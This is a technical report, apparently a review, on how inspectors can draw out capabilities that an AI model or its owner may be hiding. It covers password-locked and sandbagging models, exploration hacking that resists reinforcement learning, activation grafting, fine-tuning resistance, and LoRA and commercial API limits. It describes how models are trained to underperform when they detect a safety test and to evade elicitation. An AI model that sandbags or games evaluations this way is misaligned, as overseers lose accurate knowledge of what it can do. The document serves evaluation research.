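Training on other tasks worked on Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. A single science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. In the later analysis, a reasoning demonstration raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but left its hacking score unchanged. An owner with one specific ability to hide has more reason to build a model like Oak than like Cedar. Greenblatt and Roger's finding that demonstrations from a restricted domain can be enough therefore gives an inspector little reassurance when the owner may be hiding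 only one skill.

Training against refusals cut them to nearly zero in both sandbaggers but did not raise their test scores. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, though often with training examples much closer to the test questions.

An inspector therefore needs demonstrations of the suspected ability itself. One may be enough, but someone has to be able to produce it. The AI Security Institute warns in its summary of the game that producing one may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. The inspector also cannot use answers from a stronger model if the inspected model is the strongest available.

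### Editing activations

Le and colleagues call their method of resetting a model's internal values reference-grafting. At a chosen layer, the model's activations form a vector h. The researchers record h when the model is answering honestly and when it is sandbagging, and take the direction v (a vector of length 1) that separates the two averages. They then replace h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

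The middle term removes whatever value h had along v, and the last term puts in t*, the average value from the honest recordings. Everything else in h stays the same.

In one small model, the value along v was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised the value from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low until about 31 (61% of the way), then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, a common technique, left it below that point and recovered only 26% of the lost performance. This helps explain why the earlier steering experiments failed.

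Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. The researchers had trained these locks with LoRA adapters. On the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two Mistral models but only 44% for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

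An inspector would find it harder to match these results, because the honest recordings for the password-locked models came from running them with the password. Niyigaba and colleagues observe that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Le and colleagues suggest that a few honest examples could replace the password. Niyigaba and colleagues did without it by starting each answer with a phrase that committed the model to being correct. They used the resulting differences to choose attention heads (parts of the model that pass information between words) and trained small changes to those heads. This brought both password-locked Mistral models to 52%, well above the result of fine-tuning all the weights.

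Grafting did not restore coherent text in circuit-broken models, because later layers undo the edit each time the model runs. Fine-tuning all the weights still brought the circuit-broken base model to 58%, so a model can resist one method but not another. Che and colleagues compared many kinds of attack and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in how well models resisted them. If that holds more widely, a model that withstands several different methods is likely to withstand others, and an inspector learns more from varied methods than from many versions of one.

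*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its edits require access to the weights, and that anyone with such access can already fine-tune. Editing appeals to an inspector mainly because it teaches the model so little. If a single edit, the same for every question, makes a model answer hundreds of questions correctly, the model must already have had the knowledge.

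### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids whatever would earn a reward, exploits the way that reinforcement learning compares attempts. A common method, GRPO, has the model try each task several times and gives attempt i an advantage, a number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. If one attempt in eight succeeds and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

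In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resist training in this way. They trained Qwen3-14B to underperform on tasks in biology and AI research, in some cases only when a cue suggested a safety test. They used LoRA adapters for at least some of these models. On one programming benchmark, a model that was only told to underperform recovered within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while one trained to underperform kept scoring low for more than 500.

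On another benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the tests, while the trained model passed about 20% when the cue was present. Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost performance in a lightly trained version but hardly any in a strongly trained one. In biology, the training rewarded correct answers, but the model's accuracy improved only on questions without the cue and fell on questions with it. The improvement shows that the training procedure worked, but an inspector who saw only the questions with the cue could easily have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

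Supervised fine-tuning reversed the effect quickly. In biology, 10 steps of training on good examples raised accuracy on questions with the cue from 80% to 98%. In programming, about 100 steps were enough even for the strongly trained version. The programming examples came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, so the demonstrator doesn't have to be more capable than the model being inspected. Jang and colleagues caution that full demonstrations may not exist for the most important abilities, and they leave training on easier tasks to later work.

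The two kinds of training can also support each other. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* describes experiments in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming in which the supervisors could not fully check the model's work. An inspector whose staff know less about a field than the model does would be in the same position. In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning reliably brought out what the sandbagging models could do. The tasks were short, however, and The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that long projects would give a model many more chances for subtle sabotage. The method also relies on the model being unable to tell training from real use. An inspector with the weights can at least try to make the two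 look alike.

### Models built to resist fine-tuning

An owner can also train a model so that later fine-tuning works poorly. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this, because it makes published weights harder to misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that resistance can only make this harder.

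Protective training that only raises the number of examples needed to bring out an ability can still mislead an inspector. Suppose an inspector sets a limit of 1,000 examples, and the owner's protective training raises the number needed to 10,000. The run fails, and the inspector concludes that the ability is absent. Raising the limit to 10,000 would bring it out, but that much training might also teach the skill to a model that never had it. The main clue that an ability is hidden rather than missing is how little training the model needs, so resistance to fine-tuning makes the two harder to tell apart. The owner doesn't face this problem, because it can keep a copy of the weights from before the protective training.

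Slow learning can also have an honest cause. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that it makes it harder to teach the model harmful skills from a few examples. In one case, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering they tested for gpt-oss was ineffective.

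A filtered model and a protected one may both learn slowly in biology and normally in everything else. The inspector may not be able to tell them apart from the weights alone. Records of the pretraining data would help, but the inspector would have to get them from the owner.

### The inspector's resources and the owner's

The owner's advantage is easiest to quantify in computing power. Training every parameter with Adam, the usual algorithm, takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.1 terabytes, close to the total memory of the eight H200 processors that the blue team used. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes, or well over 100 such processors, plus more memory for the intermediate results of training.

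OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the best-documented attempt to draw out a model's full capabilities, but METR's review shows that even an expert team can leave much room for improvement. METR saw an early draft and preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, including seven on better elicitation, and marked six of the 17 as highly urgent.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in biology protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a model's ProtocolQA score could have decided whether OpenAI classed its biological abilities as "High", the level that its safety policy treats as dangerous. METR advised training on material closer to the test, and OpenAI added synthetic protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. METR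 also asked for more checks on the test itself. An earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight in its table. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations done and the sixth only partly done, because OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for the "High" class. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that made its report subject to OpenAI's approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published study, but it says its conclusions did not change.

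METR notes that the study did not cover groups with more resources than its assumed attacker, such as a biology company that retrained the model extensively and then published the result. The gpt-oss results therefore support an upper bound for the attackers OpenAI had in mind, but not for a state or a large company with the same weights.

### From research models to real ones

Password-locked models are artificial, but this matters less to an inspector who distrusts the owner than to one who distrusts the model. A dishonest owner might deliberately train a model to fool evaluators, as the red team did in the auditing game.

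However, a real owner could put in far more work than the red team, which had three or four members. The rules also barred the team from training models specifically to defeat detectors that read their internal values. The sandbagging models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the tests had clear right answers. Many of the hidden-ability models in these studies were made by giving an ordinary model brief, narrow training, which may be easier to reverse than concealment trained in throughout a model's development. Jang and colleagues call their success with supervised fine-tuning "encouraging but expected" for this reason.

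A model might also perform well during training to avoid further changes, but continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it in their experiments. An inspector can check for it by testing the trained model on tasks that resemble real use and differ in format from the training examples.

An inspector can't get a general value for d from the published studies, but with the weights can estimate it directly for some kinds of concealment. Greenblatt and Roger propose password-locked models for stress-testing elicitation methods, and an inspector could lock copies of the model under inspection. One team would hide abilities the model openly has, and another would try to recover them without knowing how the first team hid them. If the second team recovered 19 out of 20, the best estimate of d would be 0.95, but the 95% confidence interval would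 run from about 0.75 to nearly 1. At the low end, a failed run on the real model would favor absence by only 4 to 1. The estimate would also cover only the kinds of concealment the first team had thought of.

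## Access limited to LoRA adapters

With LoRA-only access, the inspector can train the model but can't change its original weights. Owners have practical reasons to prefer this, since a single server can load the original weights once and run many customers' adapters alongside them, and an adapter is a small file of little use to a thief who lacks the model. But an adapter may fail where full fine-tuning would have succeeded. Research so far suggests that this risk is small when training only has to bring out an ability the model already has, and larger when it has to supply a lot of new knowledge.

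### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Their product is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. The number r is the adapter's rank, and α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength.

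The rank is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can act. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds α(a · x)b to the output. This is the fixed vector b, scaled in proportion to the input's component along a. A rank-16 adapter adds 16 such terms, each with its own a and b. An unrestricted change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4,096.

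A rank-r LoRA adapter for an m by n weight matrix has r(m + n) parameters, compared with mn in the matrix itself. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.78% of the matrix's 16,777,216.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. The program computes the loss as usual but updates only A and B. After training, the inspector can keep the adapter separate or add it to W.

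The first step shows what the restriction does. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent in full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. With LoRA, the first step sets B to −η(α/r)GAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and the resulting change to the model is:

ΔW = −η(α/r)²GAᵀA

The factor AᵀA lets through only the part of the gradient that lies along the r directions in A. This is why *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter as a gradient compressor. Later steps also update A, so training can move toward more useful directions.

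### Where adapters match full fine-tuning

The most systematic comparison is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company sells LoRA training through its Tinker service, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The researchers used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including one with 30 billion parameters, and adapters of rank 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each condition.

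The supervised training experiments used one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same pace. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept falling, but each further example reduced it less than in full fine-tuning.

In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods worked best with small batches, so an inspector who can choose the batch size can avoid most of this gap by using small ones.

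The choice of which layers to adapt mattered more. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's information separately and hold most of the parameters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP layers alone, even with similar numbers of parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 MLP adapter with about 240 million parameters did better than a rank-256 attention adapter with about 250 million. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results further.

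Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and even rank-1 LoRA adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learning curves were similar for full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank tested.

### The capacity calculation

Thinking Machines Lab explains the result at rank 1 by counting how much information training supplies. In the reinforcement learning method it used, which is similar to GRPO, an attempt carries news about which answers are right only through its advantage. Everything else in the update depends on the model's own behavior. With right-or-wrong grading, the advantage supplies roughly one bit per attempt. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each:

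10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold around 6 million bits, 19 times as much information as the training could provide. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained only with reinforcement learning, learned from 5.3 million attempts. By the same estimate, a low-rank adapter could have stored everything the model learned from those attempts, and the researchers predict that LoRA would reproduce the result.

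The model learns at most one bit per attempt, and if every attempt fails it learns nothing, whatever the adapter's rank. A higher rank therefore would not help an inspector against exploration hacking.

Supervised examples carry far more information. The loss on typical text is about one bit per token, so a model needs to store at most roughly one bit per token to memorize a dataset. A thousand demonstrations of 500 tokens each would take at most about 500,000 bits, which still fits easily into a rank-1 adapter, but a billion tokens of scientific papers would not fit.

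An adapter with enough room for the training data can still do worse than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. A rank-16 adapter on that model has about 40 million parameters and can hold some 80 million bits, yet it trailed full fine-tuning from the first pass through the data.

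### Where adapters fall behind

Biderman and colleagues used adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. The table gives percent accuracy on a test of either short programs or grade-school mathematics. The LoRA column shows the best result at rank 256.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 |
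| Raw program code, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3 | 29.3 |

Rank 256 was nearly enough for questions and answers, but lower ranks were not enough for programming, where rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes. On raw code, the best adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA underperforms on very large datasets that resemble pretraining.

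The adapters also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After training on programming questions, the model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and language, while the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4%. This helps an inspector who wants to test several abilities after one training run.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods can reach the same accuracy while changing the model differently. They studied RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, and two Llama models with 7 billion parameters. LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices that were nearly unrelated to the original ones, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions. Weakening these new directions, called "intruder dimensions", after training restored much of the model's general language ability and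 barely affected its performance on the new task. The intruder dimensions disappeared when LoRA's rank was very high, 2,048 in one Llama model.

When the researchers trained a model on one task after another, intruder dimensions accumulated and the model forgot more of the earlier tasks. An inspector looking for several abilities should therefore start each run from the original model rather than keep training the same adapter.

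The strongest evidence against LoRA comes from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They taught models to carry out customer-service procedures with many branches, for booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom and handling insurance claims. The insurance procedure had 55 steps and 2,381 possible routes. The models had to work out each procedure from sample conversations alone. Two AI judges rated how well each model followed the procedure, from 1 to 5.

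| Procedure and model | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, Qwen 2.5 3B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel, Qwen 2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom, Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Zoom, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance, Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
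| Insurance, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

On travel booking, the rank-32 adapter reached a lower loss on unseen conversations than full fine-tuning, 0.81 compared with 0.89. It predicted the wording better but skipped steps or ended conversations too early. This weakens the supervised results from Thinking Machines Lab, which measured loss rather than task success, but not the lab's reinforcement learning results, which measured correct answers. An inspector should judge a run by testing the trained model on the target ability, not by its loss.

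Dennis and colleagues argue that the failure is structural. In their fully fine-tuned models, the change to each weight matrix was spread over hundreds of directions, and the best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of it. But an adapter doesn't have to copy the change that full fine-tuning made. Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning produced changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, though they pointed out that a low-rank solution might still exist.

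Overfitting could explain part of the gap. For the fully fine-tuned travel model, the researchers used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen conversations. They say they trained the adapters for 20 passes, although the rank-32 adapter's loss was lowest after three. They also tried only one learning rate for LoRA and one family of models. The results still give an inspector reason to be cautious with long tasks that require keeping track of what has already happened.

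These studies used models with at most 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. The original LoRA paper reported that adapters matched full fine-tuning on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but it used easier tasks. Few studies have tested whether adapters match full fine-tuning on today's largest models.

### The learning rate

The best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated the ratio at 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the lab's preliminary evidence suggests a ratio of around 15. Because B starts at zero, changes to A have almost no effect at first, so a short run needs a higher rate to make up for the slow start. The researchers have no adequate explanation for the tenfold ratio.

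An inspector who copies the learning rate from a full fine-tuning run may train the adapter at far too low a rate and wrongly conclude from the poor result that the model lacks the ability. The learning rate needs the largest increase in the short runs that suit a search for hidden abilities.

Badly chosen learning rates can also produce a misleading gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two 400-million-parameter models to recognize unsafe prompts. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they searched for each method's best rate in the same way on one of the models, the gap closed. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. With good settings, ordinary LoRA matched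 or beat most of its more elaborate variants.

An inspector limited to adapters could also improve the demonstrations by adding short explanations. Alderete and colleagues raised the accuracy of a LoRA-tuned model by 4 points by training it to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict. An empty sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from the content of the reasons.

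### What a failed LoRA run shows

A failed LoRA run is stronger evidence that the model is not hiding an ability than that the owner could not add it through heavy training. Unlocking a hidden ability should need little capacity. In one study described earlier, training as few as 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning. Heavy training may involve billions of tokens, and adapters do worst at that scale.

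Suppose that a LoRA run would reveal 90% of hidden abilities but only 40% of the abilities the owner could add. These figures are illustrative. If the owner does not interfere and a model always fails when the conclusion is true, a failure favors the absence of a hidden ability by 10 to 1:

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

For the conclusion that the owner could not add the ability, the ratio is only about 1.7 to 1:

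1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

Starting from even odds, the inspector would be 91% sure that the model is not hiding the ability, but only about 63% sure that the owner couldn't add it.

### A model that hides a skill

Password-locked models are a good test of the first conclusion. In Greenblatt and Roger's experiments, mostly on models with about 7 billion parameters, one demonstration often recovered most of a skill that involved writing long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. One of four letters supplies at most 2 bits, so 512 questions supply at most about 1,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could hold thousands of times as much.

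The quality of the demonstrations limited recovery more than their number did. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but did not regain its own full ability, however many examples it saw. In a small artificial task, unlocking models trained from the start to hide an ability took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterward, though the total was still small.

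There is also a mathematical reason to expect adapters to work. Suppose the owner hid an ability by adding a low-rank adapter and merging it into the weights:

W_locked = W + B₁A₁

If the inspector can adapt the same matrices as the owner, at a rank at least as high, the inspector's adapter could in principle equal −B₁A₁, which would cancel the lock exactly. Training still has to find a change that works, but the adapter has enough capacity to represent one. This case is realistic, since the red team in the auditing game made one of its sandbagging models with a LoRA adapter. If the owner trained every weight to hide the ability, an exact reversal might need a high rank, but the inspector only needs the ability to reappear.

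In the most direct comparison, Niyigaba and colleagues tested LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning on four locked models. LoRA did better on three and slightly worse on the fourth, though both methods did poorly on some of the models.

### A model whose training data were removed

The second conclusion can be tested on a model that never learned a subject. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data. Their strong filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

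The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on papers about the subject. Each run covered 305 million tokens over two passes and took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred.

Two of the four training runs used LoRA and two changed every parameter, but the researchers report the average of all four. The results therefore don't show how much training only the adapters could restore. The researchers list the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for both methods. If the LoRA runs did use that rate, the tenfold rule suggests it was too low for them.

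The capacity calculation gives a rough estimate of the rank this training would need. The training used 305 million tokens over two passes, so about 150 million were distinct, and they contain at most 150 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them would take 75 million parameters, or a rank of about 28 on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Capacity could therefore limit a rank-8 adapter but should not limit a rank-64 one. But full fine-tuning also had difficulty, so capacity was probably not the main obstacle.

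If an inspector trained one of the filtered models with LoRA and failed to recover the filtered knowledge, they would be right to conclude that the model had no hidden knowledge, but could easily be wrong to conclude that the owner couldn't add it. An owner who kept the removed documents could train every parameter on them for far longer than 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be an attacker's main cost, and report spending more than $200,000 to make their dataset and related datasets and tests. A state or a large company could easily afford that.

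The owner might not need to train the model. The filtered models answered questions about the subject well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A model with a search tool could look up much of what it had never learned. An inspector who wants to know what the owner could achieve should therefore also test the model with access to relevant documents.

### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

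The same study suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. The researchers also used circuit breaking to suppress dangerous knowledge in some models, then trained these models and the filtered ones on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

An inspector could do the same by training a LoRA adapter on unrelated text. If the model's virology score rises, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, since the text could not have taught it. If the score stays the same, the inspector learns less, because concealment can survive unrelated training, as it did in Oak, one of the models in the auditing game.

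Training can teach a model to guess better on a multiple-choice test without teaching it the subject. On the original version of the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the alternatives. A gain that appears only in the multiple-choice version may reflect better guessing.

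### Layers and ranks the owner allows

The owner can grant LoRA-only access but make it nearly useless by restricting where adapters can go. Allowing them only on attention layers would exclude the MLP layers, where they work best, and a high rank would not make up for this. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Thinking Machines Lab put a separate adapter on each expert. If the owner allowed adapters only on the parts that every token uses, inspectors could not adapt most of such a model's parameters.

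The rank an inspector needs depends on the purpose of the run. Rank 1 may be enough for reinforcement learning or a few hundred demonstrations, if adapters cover all the layers. An inspector who doesn't know how the owner might have hidden an ability has reason to ask for a higher rank, perhaps 64. Estimating what heavy training could add requires at least rank 256, and even that would probably be too low, judging by the results on raw code and mathematics.

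Training several adapters in sequence can get around a rank limit. ReLoRA trains an adapter, merges it into the weights and starts again with a new one. The rank of a sum of matrices can be as high as the sum of their ranks, so ten rounds at rank 16 can produce a change of rank 160. An owner who wants the original weights left untouched could still allow this by freezing each finished adapter and adding the next one beside it. To limit the rank of the total change, the owner would have to limit the number of adapters as well as the rank of each.

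Stacked adapters also let the inspector run the locked-copy test described earlier without changing the original weights. One team trains an adapter that hides an ability, and a second team tries to recover the ability with another adapter. If the second team often fails, either the permitted layers and ranks are too restrictive or its methods are poor. Frequent success would be less informative, because an adapter of the same rank on the same layers can in principle always cancel the first one. An ability that the owner hid by training every weight might be harder to recover.

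## Limits on training settings in the owner's API

In hosted fine-tuning, the inspector uploads a file of training examples and chooses from a short list of settings. The owner's software sets the rest. A run can miss an ability even when the owner is honest, because the list may not include the settings needed to bring it out. In the formula for a failed run, this lowers d, the chance that an honest run reveals an ability the model has.

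### What commercial services let a customer set

OpenAI's supervised method has three main settings. According to the API reference page *Create fine-tuning job*, customers can choose 1 to 50 epochs (passes over the data), batches of 1 to 256 examples and any learning-rate multiplier above zero. They can also fix the seed, which controls the random choices in a run, so that repeating a job should give the same result. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends starting with the defaults, which OpenAI picks based on the dataset's size.

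A second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. Its standard loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Customers can set β to any value up to 2, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the original. The method suits an inspector who can tell which of two answers is better but can't write an excellent one.

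For reinforcement learning, the customer supplies the prompts and a grader. OpenAI's *Methods* lists a few other settings, including how much compute the run spends exploring possible answers and the model's reasoning effort. OpenAI controls the algorithm, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says only that the algorithm applies policy-gradient updates. GRPO is also a policy-gradient method.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, with the same three supervised settings. The service trains LoRA adapters, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, but the settings listed there do not include the adapters' rank or the layers they cover. Google's service for its Gemini models lets customers choose the adapter size, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, but has no batch-size setting. For open models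 such as Llama 3.1, Google offers both full fine-tuning and LoRA, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

Amazon Bedrock has the tightest published limit on training length. *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) gives a range of one to five epochs for Amazon's Nova models. The lists of models come from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

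| Service | Supervised settings | Models for supervised training | Models for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families | o4-mini |
| Microsoft Foundry | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, four open models | o4-mini, GPT-5 (private preview) |
| Google Cloud | Epochs, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier | Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
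| Amazon Bedrock | For Nova: epochs, learning-rate multiplier, warm-up steps | Nova family, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B |

Google added general support for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Many of the other closed models are small or old. Claude 3 Haiku, the only Anthropic model on Amazon's list, dates from March 2024. A successful run on an older model suggests that its owner's newer models can do at least as much, but a failed run shows little about the newer models.

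### Tinker

With Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines Lab, the user writes the training program and the company handles the distributed computing. The program runs on an ordinary computer and sends low-level commands to the service. One command computes the loss and its gradient on a batch of examples sent with it. Another updates the adapter using the Adam algorithm. Others generate answers from the current model or save its state.

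Users can therefore change the learning rate at any step, test the model at any time and stop when its score peaks. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that they can also supply any differentiable loss function, though this requires an extra pass through the model. An inspector could use a custom loss to penalize unnecessary changes to the model. Users choose the adapter's rank, which is 32 by default, and can download the trained weights. Tinker trains only adapters, though Thinking Machines said in early documentation that it expected to add full fine-tuning.

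Tinker offers open models such as Llama and Qwen, which an inspector could download anyway. It matters for inspections because it shows that an owner can keep a model's original weights on its own servers and still give outsiders control of the training. An owner who offers only three settings does so for product or security reasons, not because the technology requires it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

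OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. The timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations* has three stages:

- On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never used fine-tuning.
- On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs either.

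Customers can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini, the only model its reinforcement fine-tuning method supported, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Microsoft plans to let existing customers keep training GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027.

OpenAI's public guides list no tunable model newer than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025. Only selected customers have been able to fine-tune GPT-5. According to youngju.dev's *OpenAI RFT with Custom Graders* (2026), OpenAI announced a private test of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in October 2025, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also lists it as a private preview. Neither company lists as tunable the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI now recommends as replacements for the older ones.

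Even without a commercial fine-tuning product, OpenAI could still run fine-tuning jobs privately for a government. The GPT-5 test shows that it has trained models for chosen customers without offering the service to everyone. An inspector could then negotiate the settings and ask for an interface like Tinker's. But an inspector using a private system would have no other users to compare results with, whereas if training stopped working on a system with thousands of customers, many of them would notice.

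### Learning rate and training length

The learning-rate setting on these services is a multiplier, so its effect depends on a base rate that the owner chooses. Microsoft multiplies the setting by the rate used in the model's original training and suggests values between 0.02 and 0.2. Google multiplies the setting by its own recommended rate. An inspector who doesn't know the base rate can't tell what learning rate a multiplier of 1 produces. This uncertainty matters most for adapters, which need a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does.

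The number of updates also limits how far the model can move. It depends on the number of examples N, the number of epochs E and the batch size B:

T = N × E / B

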